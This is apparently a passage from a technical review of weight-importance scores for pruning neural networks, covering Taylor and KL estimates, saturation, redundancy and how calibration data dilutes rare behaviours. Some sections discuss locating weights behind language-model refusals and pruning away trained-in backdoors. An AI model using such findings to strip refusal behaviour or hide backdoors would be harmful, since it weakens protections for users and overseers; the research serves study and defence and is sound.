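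Expected Safety Impact therefore doesn't predict what happens when a weight becomes zero. Two weights of 0.0001 and 0.05 in the same matrix would get the same score if they had the same gradient, although removing the second would have 500 times the first-order effect. Multiplying the same gradient by the weight instead would give an estimate of the effect of removal. Expected Safety Impact is better suited to predicting the effects of further training, and Qi and colleagues use it to choose which weights to update or freeze. They report that adding noise to its top-ranked weights harms safety more than adding noise to the top-ranked weights from SNIP or Wanda.

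Like the original form of SNIP, the score averages across answers before taking the absolute value. A weight that makes some answers safer and others less safe can therefore get a low score, because the opposite effects can cancel out.

### Change in the whole output distribution

Comparing all the output probabilities before and after removal avoids the need to choose one number. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy. If $p_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, and $p_d(y)$ is its probability after a weight changes by $d$, then

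$$\mathrm{KL}(d) = \sum_y p_0(y)\,\log\frac{p_0(y)}{p_d(y)}$$

This way of ranking parameters also works for n-gram models, which predict the next word from stored statistics about short word sequences. In *Entropy-based Pruning of Backoff Language Models*, Stolcke showed how to exactly and efficiently compute the divergence caused by removing one stored sequence. He reduced a speech recogniser's language model to 26% of its size without increasing recognition errors. Large neural networks have no comparably efficient way to compute the divergence exactly, so a Taylor expansion is the obvious substitute.

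But the first-order term is always zero. The divergence is zero when the weight hasn't changed and can never be negative, so $d = 0$ is a minimum, where the slope is zero. Researchers run into this when they use self-distillation, which compares a model with its own original outputs. *SDMPrune* (Zhu and Shen, 2025) uses a self-distillation loss during pruning to keep information about words other than the correct one. That loss starts at zero and gives no gradient for the first scores, so SDMPrune has to begin with the ordinary loss. *SlimSAM* (2023), which prunes an image model, found that comparing the model's output with itself gave "consistently zero" gradients, and altered the target slightly to get usable ones.

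The leading term is therefore the second-order one. Because the probabilities always sum to 1, the curvature of the divergence at $d = 0$ equals the average squared gradient of the log-probability:

$$F = \sum_y p_0(y)\left(\frac{\partial \log p_0(y)}{\partial w}\right)^2$$

This is the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix for one input, and averaging it over the calibration set gives the overall value. For removal, $d = -w$, so

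$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2 F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}\!\left[(w\,g_y)^2\right]$$

where $g_y$ is the gradient of the loss when $y$ is the target. The right-hand side is half the mean squared first-order score, with the targets drawn at random from the model's own predictions.

Squaring the first-order terms of a loss therefore estimates how much the output distribution will change. This estimate needs no labels, unlike the mean of squares in the previous section, which takes its targets from the data. It also holds even if the model's probabilities don't match the data.

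### Saturation

Saturation is a problem for several of these scores. Suppose a model can either refuse or comply, and it refuses a harmful request with probability 0.999. The logit margin between the two options is then $\ln(0.999/0.001) \approx 6.91$. Suppose also that shrinking a certain weight to zero lowers this margin linearly, by 10 in total.

With refusal as the target, the loss is $-\ln p$, and its slope with respect to the margin is $-(1-p) = -0.001$. The first-order estimate of the increase in loss is therefore $0.001 \times 10 = 0.01$. In fact, the margin falls to $-3.09$, the probability of refusal drops to 4.3%, and the loss rises by 3.14, about 300 times the estimate.

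| Quantity | Predicted change | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | −10 | −10 |
| Loss on the refusal | +0.01 | +3.14 |
| Probability of refusal | −0.01 | −0.96 |
| Entropy, in bits | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| KL divergence, second-order estimate | 0.05 | 3.13 |

Only the logit margin gives the right answer, partly because the margin is linear in the weight in this example. In a real network, a score based on the margin would also have some Taylor error. The Wanda score doesn't use a gradient, so it can't saturate in this way.

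In practice, the KL estimate can also be far too low when few answers are sampled. Almost all of its 0.05 comes from the one sampled answer in a thousand that complies, because the loss has a large gradient there. If someone samples one answer to each of 128 such requests, there is only about a 12% chance that any answer complies. If none does, the estimate drops to 0.00005.

Expected Safety Impact can saturate too, because the judge's rating is a probability. If the judge is almost certain that an answer is safe, small changes to the answer barely affect the rating. The soft tokens can also saturate. When the first model is nearly certain of its next token, most noise draws put almost the entire total on that token, so very little gradient passes through.

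A small gradient doesn't necessarily change how weights rank. In the two-way choice, every weight's loss gradient is its margin gradient times the same factor, $-(1-p)$, so a weight that lowers the margin by 10 still scores ten times as high as one that lowers it by 1. With a larger vocabulary, $1-p$ is still a common factor for a single token, but it multiplies the gradient of the margin between the target and a weighted average of the alternatives.

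The ranking can change when the score is averaged over examples, because each example has its own factor. Suppose the model refuses a second request with probability 0.5. Removing weight A lowers the margin by 10 on the first request only, and removing weight B lowers it by 0.1 on the second request only. The average absolute loss-based score is then 0.005 for A and 0.025 for B. B's score is five times higher, even though removing B lowers the refusal probability on the second request only from 50% to 47.5%, while removing A lowers it on the first request from 99.9% to 4.3%.

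The same thing can happen within a single answer, since its loss is a sum over tokens. If the tokens that signal a refusal have a probability close to 1 but the wording of the rest of the sentence is less predictable, the weights that affect the wording can get the highest scores. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) computed SNIP and Wanda scores on refusals that Llama-2-7B-chat itself wrote. The model probably gave many of those tokens a high probability, so saturation may have affected the SNIP scores. The researchers also prepared a version of the data with only the part of each answer that signals the refusal. This reduces the influence of later wording, but most of the remaining tokens may be saturated.

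Comparisons between datasets are even more prone to distortion. If the model gives the right next word a probability of 0.5 on ordinary text and 0.999 on refusals, a weight with the same effect on the margin in both gets a score 500 times larger on ordinary text. Subtracting one raw score from the other would then make almost every weight look more important for utility than for refusal. Wei and colleagues remove this difference in scale by ranking the weights separately on each dataset. But ranking doesn't correct the distortion within each average, where the requests that the model refuses most confidently count the least.

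## How well does a first-order score predict what removing weights does?

First-order scores predict the effect of removing a single filter from an image network quite well. They are less reliable for removing many weights at once, because the effect of removing one weight depends on which others remain. They can also predict the wrong direction of the effect for the weights with the most extreme scores.

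### Agreement with the exact test

The most direct check is to rank the same units by score and by the exact effect of removing them, then compare the rankings. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues did this for three image networks trained on ImageNet. They removed one filter at a time, measured the effect, and calculated the rank correlation between these effects and several scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

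| Network | First-order score, all layers together | First-order score, average within a layer | Size of the weights, all layers | Their 2016 score, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.965 | 0.870 | 0.587 | 0.287 |
| VGG11-BN | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.812 | 0.968 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.932 | 0.849 | 0.300 | 0.472 |

The first-order score predicted the effect of removing weights much better than the size of the weights did. Its predictions were less accurate within a single layer, so some of the overall correlation comes from distinguishing important layers from unimportant ones. The 2016 score, also first-order, did poorly on ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201. Molchanov and colleagues attribute this to its way of making layers comparable, which they say fails in networks with skip connections (paths that carry activations past a layer).

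These results are for whole filters, scored with a gate after batch normalisation. Scoring the filters of ResNet-101 directly from their weights lowered the correlation to 0.874. Safety researchers usually score individual weights in language models, and a good result for filters doesn't guarantee a good result for those weights.

A high rank correlation can also hide serious mistakes about a few units. Suppose a network has 10,000 filters and a score ranks them perfectly, except that it puts the ten most important at the bottom. The rank correlation would still be about 0.994, but pruning the lowest-scoring filters would remove those ten first.

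### Removing a weight is not a small step

A first-order estimate is usually most reliable for small weights, because the curvature term it ignores grows with the square of the weight. This helps in compression, which removes the lowest-scoring weights, many of which are small. But researchers looking for the weights behind a behaviour use the highest-scoring weights, which are more often large.

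*NIRVANA* (Ai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a first-order score of the model's output to choose which neurons and attention heads to remove from language models. Ai and colleagues point out that removing a large weight can distort the output significantly even if its gradient is small. Multiplying the gradient by the weight only partly solves this, because the score is still zero whenever the gradient is zero, however large the weight is.

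Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, tested what happens when the most extreme-scoring weights are removed from language models. Their score for a weight $w$ with gradient $g$ is

$$\mathrm{WAG} = -w\,g$$

This is the first-order Taylor score with its sign kept. Datta and colleagues interpret it as sensitivity to relative changes, since $w\,g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the log of the weight's size. If a weight changes by a small fraction $\epsilon$ of its value, the loss changes by about $-\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{WAG}$. Removing the weight means setting $\epsilon = -1$, far outside the small changes that their proof covers.

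The experiments tested LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B on programming, arithmetic and commonsense reasoning. In LLaMA3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights (one in two million) chosen by the size of their WAG scores brought performance on most of the tests close to zero. Choosing weights by the gradient alone or by the weight's value alone did much less damage. On one arithmetic problem, Qwen3-4B repeated the name "Greg" endlessly after 8,000 weights were zeroed using WAG scores, but it solved the problem when the same number were zeroed using either of the other two methods.

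These baselines are weak because neither estimates the effect of removing weights. Comparing against the Wanda score or a curvature score would be more informative.

The experiment also shows that the sign of the score is unreliable. Zeroing the weights with the most negative scores should have lowered the loss, but it also made the models collapse. Weights with large scores of either sign mattered, but the sign was wrong for half of them, as it was for $w_1$ in the two-weight model. Step size may not be the only cause of this mismatch, since Datta and colleagues removed the weights in groups and measured test performance rather than loss.

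Earlier work described "super weights", single weights whose removal can ruin a language model. Datta and colleagues don't cite that work, and it is unclear how the weights they selected relate to super weights. A few super weights among the 1,500 could account for most of the collapse, or the collapse could require removing hundreds of weights together. Removing the 1,500 one at a time would help distinguish these possibilities and take only about 1,500 runs of the test. Most of the selected weights were in the models' last layers, though even the most affected layer of Gemma3-12B lost at most 6,665 of its 224 million weights.

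The collapse is good evidence that extreme scores can identify important weights. It doesn't show that low-scoring weights are unimportant, and redundancy is one reason they might still matter.

### Weights that back each other up

Suppose two parts of a model, $a$ and $b$, contribute to an output that cannot exceed 1:

$$\text{output} = \min(1,\; a+b)$$

If $a = b = 1.5$, the sum is 3 and the output is 1. A small change in either part has no effect, so the gradients, first-order scores and curvature are all zero. Removing either part alone leaves a sum of 1.5, so the output is still 1, but removing both reduces the output to 0.

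Like the gradient, the exact one-at-a-time test fails here. It correctly finds that each part can be removed on its own, but the error comes from taking these two results to mean that both can be removed together. The table shows what happens to $b$ before and after $a$ is removed, first with the original values and then with smaller ones.

| Values | Output | First-order score of $b$ | Drop in output if $b$ is removed |
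|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1.5$, $b = 1.5$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a = 0$, $b = 1.5$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.9$ | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| $a = 0$, $b = 0.9$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the smaller values, recomputing the score after removing $a$ shows that $b$ has become essential. With the original values, the new score is still zero because $b$ alone is more than enough to keep the output at its maximum. Repeating the exact test would reveal the problem in both cases.

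Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, found that interactions of this general kind matter in a real but very small network. He trained the network on images of handwritten digits and regularly measured how much the loss would change if he removed a group of the 200 weights in its first layer. He chose the groups by the exact effect of removing each weight alone, by first-order or second-order estimates of that effect, by the size of the weights, or at random.

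At any point in training, about 35% of the first layer's weights had a negative exact score, so removing any one of them alone would lower the loss. Removing the two weights with the most negative scores lowered the loss throughout training. Removing the ten most negative lowered it early on, but after about 1,000 training steps usually raised it, sometimes by more than removing ten weights at random. Evci concluded that the weights' effects became more dependent on each other as training went on.

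Early in training, pruning with the Taylor estimates gave results close to those from the exact scores, but it did worse towards the end and sometimes made the loss jump suddenly. A better estimate of the effect of removing each weight alone would not have solved the problem, because pruning by the exact effects also failed. Evci tried to account for interactions between weights by summing each weight's row in the matrix of second derivatives. But this sum applies when every weight moves towards zero, and pruning removes only some of them.

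When Evci removed 160 of the 200 weights, scores based on absolute values did much better than signed ones. He suggests that weights with little effect in either direction also interact less with others. The size of the weight, the simplest score, did best overall and was the most stable.

That last result doesn't carry over to larger units. In the 2019 experiments of Molchanov and colleagues, removing the filters with the smallest weights from a small image network was no better than removing filters at random. In LLaMA-7B, choosing by weight size was much worse than choosing at random. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *MoreauPruner* that removing 20% of that model in whole structures left average accuracy on seven tasks at 42.7% when the structures were chosen by weight size and 52.7% when they were chosen at random. With LLM-Pruner, which uses first-order scores, it was 56.6%.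 The intact model scored 63.3%.

### Computing the scores again after each removal

An engineer can remove all the lowest-scoring weights at once, or remove a few, rescore the rest, and repeat. Repeating accounts for changes caused by earlier removals. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues compared the two approaches on ResNet-18 without retraining. Pruning by scores computed once at the start did clearly worse than pruning by exact effects remeasured after each step, even when the initial scores were exact. This confirms that outdated scores cause errors of their own.

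They also compared the approaches on ResNet-101 with retraining included. Removing 10,000 filters in one step and then retraining gave an error rate of 25.3%. Removing 100 filters at a time, with new scores and some training between removals, gave 24.6%. The training between removals also gave the network time to adapt, so the new scores may not explain the whole 0.7-point difference. They usually removed about 2% of the original filters in each round, and said that the right number depends on how closely the filters are correlated.

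Recomputing the scores after each removal only partly solves the problem of redundancy, as the example with $a = b = 1.5$ shows. It works only if a part's score rises before its last backup is removed. If the gradient stays at zero until then, the engineer learns only after deleting the last part that it was essential.

The method in *Hyperflux Pruning Reveals Importance* (Barbulescu, Alexoaie and Busoniu, 2025) temporarily removes weights during training and computes the gradient at zero instead of at the trained value. It restores a weight if moving it back towards its old value would lower the loss steeply enough. A constant pressure pushes all weights towards removal, so only those with a strong enough gradient when removed survive.

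In the redundancy example, this gradient is still zero while only $a$ is missing. When both parts are missing, the gradient becomes large for each, and the method would begin to restore them. The method also evaluates each weight repeatedly while different sets of other weights are missing, which gives it more chances to find such dependencies.

A gradient at zero is still a first-order estimate, so it can also be wrong. For $w_1$ in the two-weight model, it predicts that removal raises the loss by 3.0, when the true increase is 1.0. Barbulescu and colleagues report competitive accuracy on image networks, which shows that the method prunes well but doesn't directly measure how well it predicts the effects of removal. The method also requires continued training, so it can produce a smaller model but isn't a quick way to examine an existing one.

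### Sensitivity to tiny changes in the weights

Gradients can change noticeably when the weights barely change. Wang and colleagues showed this by converting a language model between bfloat16 and float16, two ways of storing a number in 16 bits. The conversion has almost no effect on the model's normal output, so the pruned models should be nearly identical too. They pruned both versions with LLM-Pruner and measured perplexity (lower is better) on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text.

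| Share removed | LLM-Pruner, bfloat16 | LLM-Pruner, float16 | MoreauPruner, bfloat16 | MoreauPruner, float16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25.00 | 24.85 | 25.00 | 24.95 |
| 10% | 32.10 | 32.16 | 32.22 | 32.29 |
| 15% | 61.87 | 61.15 | 60.43 | 60.43 |
| 20% | 202.86 | 210.12 | 176.24 | 174.19 |

The outcomes differ only slightly until 20% of the model is removed, though Wang and colleagues call them "drastically different". Even then, the gap for LLM-Pruner is less than 4% of its perplexity, which is already very high. The instability is real, but in this test it matters much less than how much of the model is removed.

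Their proposed solution, MoreauPruner, replaces the loss $L$ with a smoother function called the Moreau envelope:

$$L^{\rho}(w) = \min_v \left[ L(v) + \frac{1}{2\rho}\lVert v-w\rVert^2 \right]$$

The minimum balances a lower loss at $v$ against staying close to the current weights $w$. A larger $\rho$ lets $v$ move further from $w$. If $v^*$ is the minimizer, the gradient of the envelope is $(w - v^*)/\rho$, so it reflects the loss over a neighbourhood rather than the slope at one point. MoreauPruner approximates $v^*$ with several steps of gradient descent, adding random noise to the weights. It then multiplies the envelope's gradient by the weight, as in an ordinary first-order score.

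Wang and colleagues prove that, if the loss is not too steep and $\rho$ is small enough, a small change in the weights can change this gradient only by a limited amount. With 20% of LLaMA-7B's weights removed and no retraining, their method averaged 57.4% accuracy on the seven tasks, compared with 56.6% for LLM-Pruner. Averaging ordinary gradients over random noise gave 57.1%, so the envelope may account for less than half of the 0.8-point gain.

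The proof is about stability, but a stable score can still be wrong. In the redundancy example, suppose the loss is 1 minus the output. The loss is already zero, so no nearby values can lower it, and $v^* = w$. The envelope's gradient is then zero for both parts, just like the ordinary gradient.

### Predicting performance after retraining

Engineers often retrain a model after pruning it, and even the exact loss after removal may then be a poor guide to the final result. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, removed many different sets of filters from image networks, measured the training loss before retraining, then retrained each network and measured its test accuracy. If the loss predicted test accuracy well, the correlation between the two would be close to −1. It was 0.02 for ResNet-56, 0.01 for VGG-19 and 0.19 for ResNet-18.

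In a network small enough to test every combination of filters, the loss was a better guide to final accuracy as long as few filters were removed. When 20% of the filters in one layer were removed, the correlation between loss and final accuracy was between −0.60 and −0.76, depending on the layer. When 80% of the first layer was removed, it was +0.24, so a higher loss went with slightly better final accuracy. The correlation also weakened with harder images and with wider or deeper networks.

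Choosing the set with the lowest loss can still be useful in the larger networks, despite the low correlations. Only 25% of the randomly chosen sets in ResNet-56, and 37% in ResNet-18, ended up more accurate than the one with the lowest loss after pruning. In VGG-19, 71% did, so a random choice would usually have been better there. Feng and colleagues sampled these sets at random, and a search for the best possible set might have found one that did better than any they tested.

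They also pruned TinyLLaVA-3.1B, a model that processes both images and text, in four ways. The version with the lowest loss after pruning (1.16) had the worst average test score after retraining, 76.28. The version with the best score, 76.75, had a loss of 1.24 after pruning. This is weak evidence because there were only four versions and their scores differed by less than half a point.

Feng and colleagues limit their criticism to pruning followed by retraining. They say that without retraining, Taylor-based methods such as SparseGPT do better than removing the smallest weights. When a model will be retrained, they recommend designing the score with retraining in mind. They found that the loss predicted final performance much better after only a fraction of the full retraining.

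## Why can an average over ordinary inputs miss weights that matter on rare ones?

Even a score that perfectly predicts the effect of removing each weight does so only for the examples in the calibration set. When those examples are ordinary text, whether pruning keeps a weight needed for a rare behaviour depends on how rare the behaviour is.

### The average as a mixture

Suppose a fraction $e$ of all inputs are of some rare kind, such as requests that a model should refuse. Let $C$ be a weight's mean score on common inputs and $R$ its mean score on the rare ones. The overall average is

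$$\bar{s} = (1-e)\,C + e\,R$$

An engineer who removes every weight with an average below a threshold $\tau$ will delete this one if $\bar{s} < \tau$. When $C$ is below the threshold and $R$ is above it, this happens whenever

$$e < \frac{\tau - C}{R - C}$$

If $C = 0$, $R = 5$ and $\tau = 0.02$, the right-hand side is 0.004, so the weight survives only if at least one input in 250 is rare. At $e = 0.001$, its average score is 0.005 and the engineer deletes it, although its score on the rare inputs is 250 times the threshold. It would need an $R$ of at least 20 to survive at that frequency, and at least 200 at $e = 0.0001$.

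Engineers usually choose what share of the weights to remove, and this determines the threshold. Removing a larger share raises the threshold, so a behaviour has to be more common for its weights to be kept.

The formula is exact for scores that average one non-negative number per example, such as the mean of absolute values. SNIP takes the absolute value after averaging, so contributions with opposite signs can lower its score further. The Wanda score is diluted less because it uses squares. With $C = 0$, a root mean square equals $\sqrt{e}\,R$, which is 0.16 at $e = 0.001$, compared with 0.02 for a weight that scores 0.02 on every input.

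### What a sample of 128 examples contains

Sun and colleagues calibrated Wanda on 128 sequences from C4, a large collection of web text. If each sequence has an independent chance $e$ of being rare, the chance that none of the 128 is rare is $(1-e)^{128}$. This is about 88% at $e = 0.001$ and 98.7% at $e = 0.0001$.

If the sample contains no rare example, the weight's average is 0 and the engineer deletes it. A single rare example raises the average to $5/128 \approx 0.039$, almost twice the threshold, so the engineer keeps it. At $e = 0.001$, the engineer therefore keeps the same weight in about 12% of samples and deletes it in the rest. At $e = 0.01$, the true average is 0.05, which is above the threshold, but the engineer still deletes the weight in the 28% of samples that contain no rare example.

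A larger sample is more likely to include rare inputs, but each one contributes less to the average. With 1,000 examples and $e = 0.001$, the chance of including at least one rare input rises to 63%, but one adds only 0.005 to the average. The sample must now contain at least four for the weight's score to reach the threshold, and the chance of that is about 2%. A larger sample estimates the true average more accurately, but that average is below the threshold.

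For language models, the chance of sampling a rare example also depends on whether an example is a token or a whole document. A set of 128 sequences with 2,048 tokens each contains about 262,000 tokens, so a word that makes up one token in 100,000 would appear between two and three times on average. A rare kind of request usually fills a whole document, and the set has only 128 of them. Even when a rare token does appear, the Wanda score combines it with about 262,000 others.

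Good performance on ordinary text is weak evidence that the calibration sample was broad enough to cover rare behaviours. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B using a single calibration sequence, which can't cover many such behaviours. The pruned model's perplexity was 7.66, only slightly worse than the 7.26 they got with their usual 128 sequences.

### Units that stay inactive on ordinary inputs

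Some ReLU units have no effect on common inputs because their incoming sum is negative, which makes their output zero. The gradient for each outgoing weight is the unit's activation times a gradient from later layers, so it is zero. The gradients for the incoming weights are also zero, because ReLU is flat below zero. Every first-order score for these weights is therefore zero on common inputs. The exact removal test also gives zero, so the Taylor estimate is correct on these inputs.

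Under the Wanda score, an inactive unit's outgoing weights score zero, but its incoming weights can still score high because their scores depend on the activity of earlier units.

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) pruned inactive neurons to remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a network that appear only when the input contains a trigger. For example, one face recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the same person. The researchers measured each neuron's average activation on clean inputs and removed the least active neurons first, stopping when accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by more than 4%. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

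Here the goal was to remove a rare behaviour. But the procedure used no information about whether the behaviour was harmful, so it could remove a useful one just as easily.

Many current language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so exact zeros are less common. Such zeros still occur in mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token, and the others contribute nothing. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two scores that differ almost entirely in whether they include $e$, the share of tokens an expert receives. One sums the size of an expert's output over all tokens, so it ranks experts by $e\,R$. The other averages that size over only the tokens that reach the expert, so it ranks them by $R$.

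They calibrated both importance scores, the sum and the average, on C4 and removed a quarter of the experts from Qwen3-30B. On a coding benchmark, the model scored 0.001 with the sum and 0.868 with the average, almost the same as the intact model's 0.871. Both importance scores use the size of outputs instead of gradients, but the results show how much damage dilution can do. The average did worse on creative writing, where the model scored 0.570 instead of 0.623. It also did not preserve coding ability in a smaller model, OLMoE, which scored 0.341 before pruning and 0.009 after.

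### When ordinary inputs protect a rare behaviour

If a weight's score on common inputs is above the threshold, and the weight matters at least as much on rare ones, pruning keeps it however small $e$ is. Pruning is therefore much less likely to damage a rare behaviour when the behaviour relies on weights that also matter on ordinary inputs.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg also tested networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. Pruning by activity on clean inputs could no longer remove the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy. In the face network, the backdoor kept working until accuracy on clean inputs fell below 23%. In the speech network, reducing the backdoor's success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%.

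Some evidence suggests that rarity doesn't always make something fragile. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that each respond to only some inputs. It reports that rarely active features survived pruning more often than frequently active ones, both when the smallest weights were removed first and when Wanda was used. But Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that removing small weights barely changed image networks' overall accuracy but made them worse on less frequent kinds of image.

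Neither result is a good test of dilution. Choosing weights by size uses no calibration data, so there is no average in which rare inputs could be diluted. Wanda does use calibration data, but a feature usually spreads over many activations, and common inputs may use the same activations. A harder test would apply a loss-based score to weights that serve only a rare behaviour. Even if a feature survives pruning, the behaviour may not, because pruning might have removed the weights that turn the feature into an output.

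### Giving rare examples more influence

The simplest remedy is to raise the share of rare examples in the calibration set from $e$ to a larger $q$. At $q = 0.25$, the weight with $C = 0$ and $R = 5$ scores 1.25 and is easily kept. But the engineer still has to remove the same number of weights, so keeping some means deleting others. For example, a weight that scores 0.025 on common inputs and 0 on rare ones is deleted because its average score falls to 0.019.

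Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, tested different mixtures of calibration data by using SparseGPT to remove 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B. The model kept 0.4% of its coding ability with 128 sequences from C4, and 52.3% with 128 sequences split equally among general text, commonsense questions, code and mathematics. The equal mix lowered retention on general tasks only from 60.7% to 59.7%. Compared with the equal mix, a mix with extra code raised retention of coding ability to 59.8% but lowered retention of mathematical ability from 37.8% to 21.8%.

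SparseGPT also uses the calibration set to adjust the remaining weights, so better scores may explain only part of this gain. With Wanda, which doesn't adjust them, the equal mix raised coding retention from 1.3% to just 14.7%. Xu and colleagues left safety behaviours for future work.

Giving a few rare examples more influence produces noisier scores than collecting more of them. If a sample contains one rare example and 127 common ones, and the engineer gives the rare one 25% of the total influence, the scores are about as noisy as a plain average over 15 examples. A quarter of every weight's score then comes from one example, including any peculiarities it has.

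### The maximum and the tail average

Reweighting requires knowing which examples are rare. An engineer who doesn't know this can instead use each weight's maximum score over all examples, or its tail average, the mean over the highest-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of examples. The table compares these methods on 128 examples. The last column shows an ordinary weight whose scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.02, so most are small and a few are several times larger.

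| Combination | Rare weight, no rare example | Rare weight, one rare example | Ordinary weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.039 | 0.02 |
| Root mean square | 0 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Tail average, top 8 examples | 0 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5 | 0.11 |
| Rare examples given 25% of the influence | 0 | 1.25 | 0.015 |

Taking the maximum score across examples, instead of the average, keeps ordinary examples from diluting a rare example's high score, but only if the rare example is included. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) uses the maximum so that a neuron critical to one sample keeps its high score even if it matters little for the others. The method still keeps a fixed number of neurons, so this neuron is kept only if its maximum ranks high enough.

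With a maximum, one odd example can decide a weight's score. A garbled document might produce large gradients for thousands of unimportant weights, and for each of these that is kept, another weight is pruned. The ordinary weight's expected maximum also grows with the sample size, from 0.11 with 128 examples to 0.15 with 1,000. Sun and colleagues tried the maximum in place of the usual norm in the Wanda score and found that it tended to work less well, possibly because it is less smooth.

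A tail average is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. Researchers who train models to avoid large errors apply it to losses and call it conditional value at risk. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that the tail loss is an upper bound on the loss of the worst-off group when $\alpha$ is close to the smallest group's share of the data. Similarly, a tail average of scores with $\alpha = e$ can't be lower than $R$. But at $e = 0.001$, that tail contains only one example from a calibration set of 1,000. A wider tail includes more ordinary inputs, which dilute the rare weight's score again. If $\alpha$ is one sixteenth, the rare weight's true tail average is 0.08, about the same as the ordinary weight's.

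Estimates from a small tail are noisy because they use only a small part of the data. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) gives the high variance of gradients estimated from small batches as a likely reason that training deep networks on tail losses fails.

These methods also need a separate gradient for each example, as does the mean of squared first-order terms in *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026). With one rare example in a batch of 128, squaring before averaging gives the rare weight a score of $25/128 \approx 0.20$, which is 128 times larger than the $(5/128)^2 \approx 0.0015$ it gets from averaging before squaring.

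Noise may be a serious problem even without a tail. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found that importance was reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons. Scoring whole groups reduces noise but can also dilute a single neuron's high score. If one neuron in a group of 100 scores 5 and the rest score 0, the group's average is 0.05.

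### A separate calibration set

A score computed only on rare examples estimates $R$ directly, so neither $e$ nor $C$ affects it. The noise in this estimate depends on the number of rare examples. At $e = 0.001$, finding 128 of them would require sampling about 128,000 examples of ordinary text, so writing or collecting them deliberately is usually easier.

When Liu and colleagues also calibrated their expert-pruning tests on coding examples, using the same sum that had failed on C4, Qwen3-30B's coding score rose from 0.001 to 0.864 and OLMoE's rose from 0 to 0.345. Averaging over the tokens that reached each expert had barely helped OLMoE. The C4 sample probably contained too little text that used its coding experts the way coding does, and no change to the average could make up for that.

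Scoring weights on a separate set of rare examples takes another round of computation and gives the engineer two scores per weight to combine. A weight that matters can also score close to zero if the model is saturated on the rare examples, meaning it is almost certain of its output. Mishra found this in models that write out their reasoning before answering, which were almost certain of the final answer by the time they reached it. Choosing attention heads by scores on the answer tokens instead of the reasoning tokens lowered accuracy by 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points in two models.

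*GPrune-LLM* (2026) uses a second calibration set to measure how much each neuron's importance rank changes between two kinds of data. This can identify neurons whose scores from one set alone are unreliable, but it can't detect a neuron that matters only on a third kind of data.

### Behaviours without examples

Two units can both be inactive on every calibration example even though one is never active on any input and the other is essential for a behaviour that the calibration set doesn't contain. Both units score zero on every example, so the mean, maximum, tail average and any reweighted average of their scores are also zero, and none of these distinguishes the two units. Their weights may differ in size, but that doesn't show what either unit does.

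A more varied calibration set makes this situation less likely. *Frequency Matters* (2026) proposes choosing the samples that add the most new words to the set. This should help with behaviours that depend on unusual vocabulary, but a harmful request can consist entirely of common words. Even if the set has no examples of a rare behaviour, examples of a related one may activate some of the same units, and weights that the rare behaviour shares with ordinary inputs may survive pruning. An engineer can't check either possibility without an example of the rare behaviour.

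Not seeing a behaviour in the calibration set is also weak evidence that it is rare. If none of 128 random examples shows it, its frequency could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. In the backdoor experiments, Liu and colleagues knew the trigger, so they could measure how many neurons they had to remove. They point out that a real defender doesn't know the trigger and so can't tell when the backdoor is gone.

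## What do models lose on rare cases when pruning is guided by ordinary data?

A pruned model can keep most of its overall accuracy and still get much worse at recognizing unusual images or rare diseases, or at refusing harmful requests. Most researchers who measured this chose which weights to remove by size or by Wanda score. Only two of the studies in this section tested a first-order Taylor score, so the others are indirect evidence about such scores.

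### Images on which pruned networks disagree

Hooker and colleagues pruned image networks by weight size, removing the smallest weights gradually during training. At each level of pruning they trained 30 networks from scratch and compared them with unpruned ones. They looked for images where the most common answer among the pruned networks differed from the most common answer among the unpruned ones. They also counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. These are the results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes:

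| Version | Overall accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | | |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| All weights kept, 16-bit storage | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| All weights kept, 8-bit fixed-point storage | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

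With 90% of weights removed (90% sparsity), overall accuracy fell by only four points, but the damage was very uneven across classes. Some classes did better relative to the average, though the typical loss was far larger than the typical gain.

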